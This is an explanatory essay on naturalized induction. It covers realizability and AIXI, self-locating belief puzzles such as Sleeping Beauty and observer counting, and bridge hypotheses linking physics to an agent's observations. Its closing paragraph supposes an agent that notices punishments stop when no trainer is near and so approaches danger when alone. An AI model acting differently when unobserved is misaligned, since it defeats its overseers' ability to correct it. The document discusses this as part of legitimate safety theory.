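# Bridge hypotheses and self-location in learning theories for non-realizable environments

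## Agents, world models and the realizability assumption

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent that is a physical part of the world should learn about that world. It belongs to the theory of ideal reasoning, which studies what a perfect learner would do and leaves the limits of real machines for later. Most of that theory places the learner outside the world it learns about. A learner inside the world has two extra difficulties. The world is too big for it to describe in full, and even a full description would not identify which part of the world is the learner or which physical events reach it as observations.

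Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, worked on the problem under this name between 2013 and 2015. They proposed that an agent needs bridge hypotheses, which are rules that match physical events to the agent's observations and actions. Philosophers had already written about a related topic, self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is that remains even given a complete description of the world. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that have no hypothesis that fully describes the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) extended the theory to try to locate the agent within the world as well.

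A robot is in a closed room with sixteen floor tiles and a lamp in one corner that lights up on every third tick of a clock. The robot has wheels, an onboard computer and a single-pixel camera, which sends the computer a 1 or a 0 at each tick. The robot has to use this string of digits to work out how the room behaves.

### The agent outside its world

The usual theory treats the robot as a Cartesian agent, which the modeller keeps separate from its environment except for one channel for actions and one for observations. The term refers to Descartes's division of mind from body. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, picture such an agent as Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and he can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the game, is smaller than it, and is made of the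 same stuff as everything else in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite a Cartesian agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives a case where the missing contact matters. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It could also crack the box and take all ten, but that requires reversing a hash, which is a very long computation, and the box has a thermometer that causes the prizes to be destroyed if the agent runs hot. A model with only two channels cannot represent this physical side effect of thinking.

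### Weighing hypotheses

The theory of learning is well developed within the Cartesian picture. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a weight, its prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

The starting weights have to come from somewhere, and the usual choice is to favour simple hypotheses. The description complexity of a hypothesis *h* is the length in bits, ℓ(*h*), of the shortest program that specifies it. The simplicity prior gives *h* the weight

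$$w(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

so that each extra bit halves the weight. The reason, as Soares puts it, is partly one of counting: there are exponentially more long explanations than short ones, so any particular long one should get less. One could also add up the weights of all the programs that produce the same output, long and short. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that this changes the result by no more than a constant factor.

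Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the lamp. Under the regular hypothesis, a 12-bit program lights the lamp on every third tick. Under the coin hypothesis, an 8-bit program tosses a fair coin at each tick to decide whether the lamp is lit. Real programs would be longer. The prior odds are sixteen to one for the coin hypothesis. The camera then records 001001, which has probability 1 under the regular hypothesis and 1/64 under the coin hypothesis, so the odds are now four to one for the regular hypothesis.

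Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, does the same with every computer program that prints digits. The learner eliminates the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen, then gives each possible next digit a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it. If some computable probability distribution generates the digits, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It considers every sequence of actions up to a time horizon, calculates the expected reward of each under the weighted programs, takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the process after each new observation. No computer can run either scheme, but theorists use them as ideal standards.

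### Realizability

The strongest of these guarantees require the learning problem to be realizable, which means that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a weight above zero. Otherwise, the setting is non-realizable.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant, treats the hypotheses as a panel of experts. Even without the realizability assumption, a Bayesian learner's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any given expert by at most the negative logarithm of that expert's prior weight. Under the simplicity prior, this bound is ℓ(*h*) bits, so the robot's total loss can exceed that of the regular-lamp hypothesis by at most 12 bits over any length of time.

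But that guarantee covers only prediction. If no hypothesis on the list is true, the weights can oscillate forever, the learner's probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and its estimates of things it does not directly observe may be bad. The robot might predict the next pixel about as well as its best hypothesis allows and still have a useless estimate of where the lamp is. The guarantees for choosing actions are weaker still, because the existing optimality results for AIXI all assume realizability in some form.

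### Why the robot cannot hold the whole room

A robot that is part of the room has trouble satisfying the realizability assumption. Suppose its memory has 8 bits and the sixteen tiles add one bit each. The room, including the memory, then has 2²⁴ possible states, while the memory has only 2⁸, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the room. A bigger memory does not help, because it is also part of the room and adds to the room's possible states.

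The counting argument is weaker on its own than it seems, because a short program can generate a very large world. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. The robot would then have the right hypothesis in one sense, but not in the Bayesian sense, because Bayes's rule requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to each observation, and the robot cannot compute those probabilities.

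Soares considers a learner that includes only programs below a certain length and lets each run for at most *t* steps between observations. To try them all, the learner itself must run for more than *t* steps. The world that contains it must then also run for more than *t* steps, so that world is not among the programs it considers. Such a learner, he writes, "would assign zero probability to its own existence". A faster computer doesn't solve this, because raising *t* also raises the learner's own running time.

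Self-reference also creates a difficulty that faster computation would not remove. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy points out that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own next move, because the agent may read the prediction and do the opposite. AIXI has a version of this problem. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world containing AIXI is not one of those environments.

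One way around this problem is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. MIRI researchers used it to build a variant of AIXI that has the same level of computability as its environments, and for this variant the learning problem is realizable again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent itself in it. The approach requires unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the serious limitation of reflective AIXI.

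For the robot, it is more relevant that these agents still predict a sequence of percepts and actions over a channel the modeller defined in advance. Restoring realizability does not settle what that channel would be in a physical room.

### What the world is like, where the agent is, and what it observes

Discussions of embedded agents often fail to separate three questions: what the world is like, where in the world the agent is, and how physical events become the agent's observations. Actions raise the last question in reverse, since they must become physical events. MIRI's essay considers a similar division into what the agent knows about itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" between the two, though its authors doubt whether this is the right structure.

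To see that the questions are separate, suppose the first is already answered and the robot has a complete and correct program for the room, which prints the state of every tile, wheel and wire at every tick. The room contains two robots of the same make, one facing the lamp and one facing the wall. For each camera, the printout lists the voltage on the output wire, which is high when the pixel is lit. The robot must now predict which digits it will observe.

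| The robot is the one facing | High voltage is the digit | Digits over six ticks |
|---|---|---|
| the lamp | 1 | 001001 |
| the lamp | 0 | 110110 |
| the wall | 1 | 000000 |
| the wall | 0 | 111111 |

A perfect description of the room is compatible with all four rows. The robot needs one more bit to specify its location and another to specify how voltages translate to digits. Three ticks of data would be enough to distinguish the rows, but the robot can learn which row is correct only if its hypotheses already combine a description of the room with a location and a translation.

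The printout alone does not settle the translation. One could reasonably propose tracing the high voltage into the computer to see whether the program there treats it as a 1, but this requires a rule for saying which program a given piece of circuitry is running, and a list of voltages contains no such rule. Much of the later theory is an attempt to state one.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows that a world model can be correct without being useful for prediction. Writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite string of binary digits. It therefore contains a full record of any room, and of our universe too if a finite record can capture it. A very short program can print this string, but using it to predict anything also requires the record's position in the string,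 and that position takes about as many digits to specify as the record itself. Hutter therefore requires a theory to include two programs, one (*q*) that generates the world and one (*s*) that extracts the observer's record from it, and prefers the pair with the smallest total length.

In an ordinary universe, specifying an observer's location takes far fewer bits than specifying the physics. Hutter estimates 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion, a total of 111 bits. His rule-of-thumb guess for a program of known physics is 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that with better coding. Even the lower figure is 16,000 bits, so by these estimates location adds less than one per cent.

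Translation seems to take many more bits. In AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy argues that the laws of physics are not even a valid hypothesis for a Cartesian agent, because the agent's hypotheses must predict observations and the laws describe quantum fields. She calls what it takes to get from the fields to a camera's pixels "monstrous". Kosoy and Appel think this link probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do, but they give no count. Hutter's 111 bits do not contradict this, since they cover only the address. His program *s* must also describe how the observer perceives, and he gives no figure for that part.

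The Cartesian format distorts the weights in another way, which Kosoy and Appel illustrate with a towel thrown over the camera, turning every pixel black. For a learner whose hypotheses are about pixels, "ordinary physics until all the pixels go black, and different physics afterwards" is only slightly longer than "ordinary physics", so it keeps a sizeable share of the weight. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, because a towel landing on one particular camera is a complicated event when described in terms of particles, and laws of nature that depended on it would be very complicated.

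Infra-Bayesian learning is designed for cases where realizability fails. Its hypotheses are credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, so the robot can have a hypothesis about the lamp without specifying the rest of the room, and it no longer needs the complete printout. But the complete printout did not rule out any of the four rows of the table, and it is not obvious why a less complete description should do better. This leaves open whether a method that tolerates an incomplete world model also supplies the link between that model and the agent.

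## Self-locating belief in philosophy

The robot with the complete printout of its room still does not know which of the two robots it is. Philosophers have written about this kind of ignorance since at least the 1950s, usually with examples about people or gods. They mostly agree that it exists, but disagree about whether there is a rule for how likely an agent should consider each of its possible locations.

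### Centred worlds

David Lewis gave the standard example of self-locating belief in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Because they already know every fact about the world, the knowledge they lack must be of another kind.

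One could object that the gods do lack a fact, because there may be a second possible world exactly like the first except that the gods have swapped places, and neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis grants this for the sake of argument and supposes that the gods know they are in the first world. Even then, neither god knows which of that world's two mountains he is on.

He also borrows a more ordinary case from John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library. He learns more and more about the world from the books, but not that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on floor six. He can also look around, though, and if the books show that only one person sees what he sees, he can work out that he is that person. The robot does the same when it uses three ticks of data to find its row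 in the table.

A centred world is a pair (*w*, *c*), where *w* is a possible world and *c*, the centre, is an individual in it, at a particular time if time matters. An ordinary proposition is true or false of a whole world, so it cannot distinguish (*w*, *c*₁) from (*w*, *c*₂). The content of a self-locating belief is a set of centred worlds, which can include one of these pairs and exclude the other. In the robot's case there is one world (the room in the printout) and two centres.

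Lewis thought that decision theory would change "very little" if it used centred worlds. The agent would assign probabilities and utilities to them and otherwise proceed as before. Suppose Lingens knows that he is in either the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or the Widener library at Harvard, where it is up. He also knows that there is an amnesiac in each. If both men go down, only the one at Stanford gets out. Knowing the probability of that world does not help Lingens choose, because he also needs a probability that he is the man at Stanford. Lewis's framework lets him assign this probability but provides no method for finding it.

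### Sleeping Beauty

In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) showed that such numbers can also affect what an agent should believe about the world itself. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, using a drug to make her forget the first waking. Beauty knows all of this. The problem is to determine what credence (degree of belief) she should have in heads when she wakes.

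One way to reach 1/3 is by counting wakings. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the researchers should expect about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga's own argument does not need repeated runs. The three possibilities are H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) and T2 (tails, Tuesday).

1. Suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. T1 and T2 feel exactly the same to her and belong to the same world, so she should give them equal credence. It follows that P(T1) = P(T2) before she learns it as well.
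2. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. Her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads should be 1/2. It follows that P(H1) = P(T1).

All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to one, each is 1/3.

Lewis defended 1/2 in a reply published in 2001. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so waking up tells her nothing new about the coin and her credence in heads should stay where it was. He accepted Elga's first step, which gives P(H1) = 1/2 and P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4. But if Beauty then learns that it is Monday, Bayes's rule raises her credence in heads to

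$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

even if the researchers have yet to toss the coin. Lewis accepted this too. He argued that the news that it is Monday tells her something about the future, namely that she is not in it yet, and that this excuses her from matching her credence to the known chance.

A third group, the double halfers, hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday.

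| View | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis in 2001 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row has a drawback. The last appears to break Bayes's rule, which turns those three credences into 2/3. Nick Bostrom, who defends a view of this type in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), argues that the rule is not really violated, given how it handles indexical information (information about who, where or when one is). In Elga's row, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she foresaw the change and has ruled out no possible world in between. Elga accepts this as a discovery. Beauty's location in time had no bearing on the coin on Sunday, but it does on Monday, because heads is impossible if today is Tuesday.

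Most published papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem favour 1/3. A minority position, that essentially indexical information is never evidence about non-indexical matters, would block this result in general. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (Builes, 2019) argues that people who think rationality concerns single moments of a person's life should also hold this position. The question does not arise for a standard Bayesian learner, because it changes its weights only when its hypotheses disagree about an observation, and all of Beauty's hypotheses predict that she wakes up.

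### Counting observers

The same disagreement appears when the number of observers, rather than the number of wakings, depends on the coin. Philosophers have two standard rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if they were a random member of their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves as belonging to. Under the self-indication assumption, the observer also treats their own existence as evidence for worlds with many observers, and so multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it.

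Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains one observer or ten, and all of them wake up in the dark with the same evidence. Self-sampling leaves the probabilities at 1/2 each, because any observer picked at random from either world would have exactly this evidence. Self-indication multiplies by the number of observers:

$$P(\text{one}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10} = \frac{1}{11}, \qquad P(\text{ten}) = \frac{10}{11}$$

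Now each observer sees their room number, and yours is 1. This was certain in the small world and had probability 1/10 in the large one, so seeing it raises the small world's probability from 1/2 to 10/11 under self-sampling and from 1/11 to 1/2 under self-indication. If we replace the one or ten observers with one or two wakings, self-indication gives Elga's numbers and self-sampling gives the numbers in Lewis's reply.

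Both rules lead to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. The self-sampling figure of 10/11 is a small version of the doomsday argument, which infers from a person's place among all human births that there are probably not vastly more humans to come. The usual objection to self-indication is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025, preprint) retells it with two theories that the scientific evidence supports equally, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion times as many. The philosopher tells the physicists that they can stop arguing because the second theory is a trillion times more likely.

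Burock argues that the right weighting depends on how the sample was obtained. If a forest has a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten, and you spot a wolf at random, the odds are two to one that it belongs to the larger pack. If the forest has only one pack, of five or ten with equal probability, and someone has promised to show you a wolf in either case, seeing one gives you no evidence about the size of the pack. Weighting by number is right only in the first case. This seems right about wolves, but it doesn't settle which case is the better model for your own existence, because no one picked you from a group of observers.

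### Theories of a very large universe

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that if we tried to avoid both rules by using only evidence that anyone could state without the word "I", science could not test any theory on which the universe is large and random enough. In such a universe, almost every possible human observation occurs somewhere. For example, a black hole has a tiny probability of emitting a brain in any given state, so with enough black holes, one almost certainly does.

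Suppose two theories of this kind disagree about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. According to *T*₁ it is about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and according to *T*₂ it is 3.1 kelvin. Let *E* be the statement that someone observes 2.7. Both theories give *E* a probability of about one, since under *T*₂ a few deluded or oddly placed observers also get this reading. Updating on *E* by Bayes's rule therefore leaves the odds between the theories almost unchanged, and the same is true for every other measurement.

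Requiring the observations to be accurate does not help much. Random processes that can produce a brain can also produce a working instrument inside a small region at the wrong temperature, so accurate readings of every value also occur.

Bostrom solves this by replacing *E* with *E*′, the statement that *we* observe 2.7. Under *T*₁ almost every observer who takes the measurement gets this result, and under *T*₂ hardly any do. The self-sampling assumption lets us treat these fractions as probabilities, so *E*′ strongly favours *T*₁. He illustrates this with three people in three rooms. If a fair coin lands heads, two of them have black beards and one has a white beard, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. Someone who sees in a mirror that his beard is black should have credence 2/3 in heads. Learning only that somebody has a black beard would not change his credence, because that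 is true either way.

Bostrom leaves open how to choose the reference class, and he assumes a finite number of observers, although the cosmology that motivates the problem has infinitely many. But his negative argument does not depend on either point. Hutter's string of all the counting numbers, which contains a record of every room, has the same defect in a more extreme form, because a learner that checks only whether its observations occur somewhere in a hypothesis cannot rule that string out.

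Applying the self-sampling assumption also requires care in specifying hypotheses. The physicist Sean Carroll imagines two theories that differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If there are ten billion humans, a random observer in the lizard theory has about one chance in a thousand of being human. The fact that we are human would then seem to favor the theory without lizards by about a thousand to one, even with no observations of Tau Ceti.

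In a 2021 blog post, *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that this inference is wrong but does not blame the sampling rule. The name "Tau Ceti" picks out a star by its relation to us, roughly as "that star over there" would. The lizard theory therefore implies that the lizards live somewhere else and that we are not among them. Given that theory, the probability that we are human is close to one, rather than one in a thousand, so our being human does not count against it.

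Schwarz's point would not help with a theory that mentions lizards near *some* star and describes the star without referring to us. It does show that one has to check whether a hypothesis is only about the world before applying a sampling rule to it. For the robot, "the lamp is on the far side of the room" looks like a statement about furniture but also contains information about where the robot is.

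### Adlam's case against self-locating credences

Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, rejects the search for a correct rule. *Against Self-Location* (2024) divides self-locating uncertainty into two kinds. The uncertainty is superficial when the centres in question belong to different possible worlds. Someone who wakes up without an alarm doesn't know what time it is, but in each possible world the sleeper wakes at exactly one time, so this is uncertainty about which world is actual. A bodily process determined the time of waking, and a doctor could have the same credences about that time as the sleeper.

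Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the centres belong to one world and the individuals at them have the same experiences. Her example comes from a later paper by Elga, in which Dr Evil receives a credible message that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, with the same experiences. The man who reads the message doesn't know whether he is the original. Both men exist, and no physical process put "him" into one body rather than the other. Our two robots are in this position before the first tick if their memories are the same.

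Adlam claims that purely self-locating credences must obey the laws of probability, but that no particular assignment of them is rationally compelling. In the first part of the argument, scientists make five copies of a sleeping person, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year, after which their masses are in the same proportion. When the copies wake, each bets on its own number, and since they have identical experiences, they all bet the same way. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which wins for two copies out of five. But they could weight each copy's winnings by its mass, on the principle that more of a person matters more. Then the bet on 1 has a weight of 2/18 and the bet on 10 has a weight of 10/18, so they should bet on 10.

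No experiment could show which weights are correct. A gambler betting on an ordinary coin can settle on a goal and still have to find out how often the coin lands heads, but once the copies have settled how much each one's winnings count, they have nothing left to find out. Adlam concludes that in betting these credences work as a "caring measure", a term she takes from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics, and that rationality does not dictate what to care about.

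The second part is about the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives equal credence to possibilities that its evidence does not distinguish. The principle is unreliable even for ordinary events, because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. For example, the probability that a needle dropped on a wooden floor crosses a crack depends on whether you give equal credence to equal ranges of angle or to equal ranges of vertical extent. People usually drop needles without regard to the angle, so dividing by angle fits the process, but it would not fit if they aimed at the cracks. With purely self-locating uncertainty, there is no such process to determine which division to use.

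Elga has an argument for indifference that does not rest on the intuition that similar cases deserve equal treatment. Al and his duplicate are asleep while a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads is tossed, and then both wake up. Suppose one of them learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, by comparison with a case in which the experimenters wake only one of them and tell him the same thing. Let *x* be his credence, before the news, that he is Al. If this does not depend on the coin, then

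$$\frac{0.1\,x}{0.1\,x + 0.9\,(1-x)} = 0.1$$

and the only solution is *x* = 1/2.

Adlam replies that the news turns pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty, because the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, so the subject's credence after the news need not equal his conditional credence before it. This reply is consistent, but it suspends an equality that a Bayesian learner relies on at every step. Adlam's reason for suspending it here is that *x* has no uniquely rational value, which is what Elga's argument is meant to disprove. Anyone more confident in the equality than in Adlam's thesis can still accept indifference.

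Direct published replies to Adlam are hard to find, but other work bears on the dispute. The philosopher David Builes argued that a person who favours one centre over another has to disagree with a twin who has the same evidence and favours the same centre. Adlam answers that such disagreement is a fault only if there is a single right answer. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) assumes, by contrast, that every centre has a rational probability given one's evidence, and asks whether these probabilities should be equal within a world. Equal probabilities may lead to scepticism, for instance if most beings with our experiences are short-lived brains produced by random fluctuations. Favouring some centres avoids this but creates puzzles about how credences should follow known chances and one's own expected future credences.

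An older position lies between indifference and no constraint at all. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objected to Elga that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. On this view, an agent with no information about which duplicate it is would be wrong to treat the question like a fair coin toss. It might have no single probability for the answer, a situation credal sets are meant to represent.

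Bostrom's problem is the hardest one for Adlam. She holds that purely self-locating credences should play no part in testing theories, but in a large enough universe, testing whether the background radiation is at 2.7 or 3.1 kelvin seems to require them. She allows that one might rewrite much of this reasoning in terms of superficial self-location, where a physical process leads from the radiation to the reading on a particular telescope, but she does not attempt it. Until someone does, her view explains what is wrong with the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning but may also rule out the astronomers' evidence.

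### A rule, or a reason to do without one

A formal theory of agents can supply a rule for assigning probabilities to an observer's possible locations, and the simplicity prior already contains one. In Hutter's scheme, each bit needed to locate the observer halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If it takes 3 bits to pick out the robot facing the lamp and 5 bits to pick out the one facing the wall, the prior odds are four to one in favour of being the robot facing the lamp. The principle of indifference gives even odds, and nothing in the room favours either answer.

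The choice of rule often will not matter, because the robots' digits soon differ and the data then correct any prior that gave both locations some weight. But if two robots receive the same digits forever, the prior odds between them never change. The choice also matters when hypotheses disagree about how many robots there are, as in the example with one and ten observers. It will matter again for populations of copied learning agents and for hypotheses that disagree about whether the agent exists at all.

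The alternative is to make decisions without locating oneself first. Two robots with the same program and the same memory will make the same move, so the program can compare what happens if both go left with what happens if both go right. Suppose going left gives the lamp-side robot 3 units of charge and the other none, while going right gives the wall-side robot 2 units and the other none. If a unit counts the same in either battery, going left is better, and the program can work this out without a credence about which robot it is in. It does need a weight for each battery. Adlam's argument suggests treating these weights as part of the utility function, not as beliefs. This works for choosing an action, but a robot predicting its next digit still has to specify which robot's digit it is predicting.

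Both approaches take experiences as given and don't ask what makes a physical state an experience of a particular kind. In the philosophers' examples, Lingens already has a view of the shelves, and the copies already have identical experiences. Lewis reports a version of centred worlds due to Quine in which the centre is a point in space and time, and a world is centred on a cat if that point is the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. This specifies where the cat is but not what it sees. Similarly, if the robot were told that it was the one facing the lamp, it would still not know which digit a high voltage stands for.

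## Bridge hypotheses in the study of naturalized induction, 2013–2015

The robot still lacks a rule for turning voltages into digits. Rob Bensinger called such a rule a bridge hypothesis if the agent treats it as uncertain and revises it with evidence. He developed the idea in five posts on the web forum LessWrong in the winter of 2013–2014. The posts now make up the sequence *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020).

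An agent needs such rules because a physical theory and the agent's data are in different formats, and it still needs them when both use the same word. If the theory describes a tile as red and the camera outputs "red", the robot still has to assume that the tile's being red causes that output.

Bensinger defines bridge hypotheses broadly, to cover more than sensors. A bridge hypothesis might link a decision to the movement of a wheel, or equate a sensation with a certain physical state rather than treat it as an effect of one. The data can also come from inside the agent. If the robot can sense how much memory it is using, it learns that the universe contains a robot like it with at least that much memory.

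### A physical part and a bridge part

The opening post describes an imaginary agent, Cai, which receives a string of colours, CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY (cyan, yellow and magenta), and has to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is the black tile in the centre of a closed three-by-three grid. The tiles are black, white or grey and change according to fixed local laws. Cai also supposes that the four colours in each group come from the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right, in that order.

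Under Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. This translation is simple, but the laws of the grid have to be fairly complicated to fit the data. Hypothesis B has simpler laws and a more complicated translation. Both fit all sixteen colours but make different predictions about what comes next.

A complete hypothesis is therefore a pair (*w*, *b*), where *w* describes the world and *b* is the bridge. Bensinger keeps this informal, but under the simplicity prior the natural way to weigh a pair after receiving data *d* is

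$$P(w,b \mid d) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(w)-\ell(b)}\; P(d \mid w,b)$$

The last factor depends on both the physics and the bridge, so the data can only test them together. Hutter's pair of programs has the same form, with *q* as the world and *s* as the bridge.

Because complexity can move between the world model and the bridge hypothesis, the agent needs some limit on each. If bridges could be arbitrarily complex, the agent could hypothesize that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. Requiring bridges to be as simple as possible would lead the agent to conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

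### Two bridge hypotheses for the robot

Suppose the robot models its room as a four-by-four grid of cells, each bright or dark at every tick. The lamp is in cell (1,1), and a window always lights cell (4,4). The camera has pointed at the lamp for six ticks and recorded 001001.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical part | Cell (1,1) is bright on every third tick and cell (4,4) is always bright | Cells (1,1) and (4,4) are always bright |
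| Bridge part | The digit is 1 if the cell in view is bright, and otherwise 0 | The digit is 1 if the cell in view is bright and the tick number is a multiple of three, and otherwise 0 |
| Camera on the lamp, ticks 1–6 | 001001 | 001001 |
| Camera on the window, ticks 7–12 | 111111 | 001001 |

The robot could watch the lamp forever without learning which hypothesis is right. If it turns the camera to the window, one tick is enough, because at tick 7 Hypothesis A predicts a 1 and Hypothesis B predicts a 0.

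Until then, the prior decides between them. The "every third tick" clause is in the physical part of A and in the bridge part of B. If it takes 6 bits in either place and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long, the prior odds are even. But if the designer had not penalised complexity in the bridge at all, B would start out 64 times as likely as A. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) calls bridge hypotheses awkward partly because the designer might penalise one kind of complexity too little relative to the other.

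Suppose the robot turns to the window and sees a 1. A defender of B can still save it by amending the bridge so that the every-third-tick clause applies only when the camera points at the lamp. The robot can test this version by looking at the patch of floor beside the lamp, assuming both hypotheses agree that the patch is bright exactly when the lamp is. A predicts 001001 for the next six ticks, and the amended B predicts 111111. The defender could add an exception for the patch of floor, and then others until B becomes a version of the apricot universe, but each exception makes the bridge longer and lowers its weight.

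The robot can also get more direct evidence about the bridge by examining its own hardware. It might cover the lens and see whether the digits change while the lamp stays the same. It might put its transistors under a microscope and find that each has a positive or a negative voltage. Bensinger thinks this could leave only the question of which voltage is a 1. But the robot would be looking through the microscope with its camera, so it would have to rely on one bridge hypothesis to test another. People were in the same position when they discovered neurons by looking at brains with their own eyes.

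### Damage and death

AIXI also has a link between its hypotheses and its data, but the link is fixed. AIXI receives whatever digit the environment program prints, and no evidence can change this. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) calls this fixed link a bridge axiom. The designer could replace it with a more realistic one, but would need to be certain how the hardware produces the data, and any later change to the hardware could make the new axiom wrong.

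The best-known consequence is the anvil problem. In *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (Bensinger, 2014), AIXI can design its own experiments, and in one it drops an anvil on itself. All the programs it considers keep printing digits, so it compares the digits it might receive after the anvil lands. It has no hypothesis in which the anvil destroys it and the digits stop.

Allowing programs that halt is an obvious fix, but it wouldn't let the robot learn from experience that the anvil will destroy it. Suppose the shortest program that fits the robot's history has *n* bits, and adding "and stop when the anvil lands" takes another 10 bits. Both programs fit everything the robot has seen, so the odds stay at their prior value of 1,024 to one against stopping. The anvil's landing is the first event that could change these odds, but it destroys the robot before the robot can update them.

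An agent with a bridge hypothesis can predict, without an extra clause, that a crushed camera will produce no more data. It can learn from other objects that anvils crush metal, which belongs to the physical part. The bridge has to allow for the absence of observations, for example by treating the agent's digits as coming from the voltage on the camera's wire, with no digit when there is no voltage signal. In a reply to a reader, Bensinger noted that an agent can never update on its own death afterwards, so any correct belief it has about death must be a prediction.

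The same flaw can lead AIXI to misjudge less drastic damage. If AIXI had noticed that its lens sometimes gets gritty, it might infer that smashing the camera would give it a clearer view. Adding a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's transistors would not help much. AIXI might learn to predict the scanner's readings very well, but its equation computes every future action from the full record of past data, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which hardware damage corrupts that record.

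By contrast, suppose Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible and has a bridge hypothesis that links its perceptions to a sensor on its left side. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) explains that Cai can infer that losing the sensor would make its beliefs less accurate and its actions worse, resulting in fewer grey tiles. So it has a reason to protect the sensor even if no one has ever punished it for damaging one.

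Much of *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests that training could make up for the missing hypothesis if a person reduced the agent's rewards as it approached a cliff. Bensinger replies that this would teach the agent what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not cover unfamiliar hazards. The agent might also suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff and decide that finding out was worth the small punishments. If it noticed that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them, it could go to the edge when it was alone.

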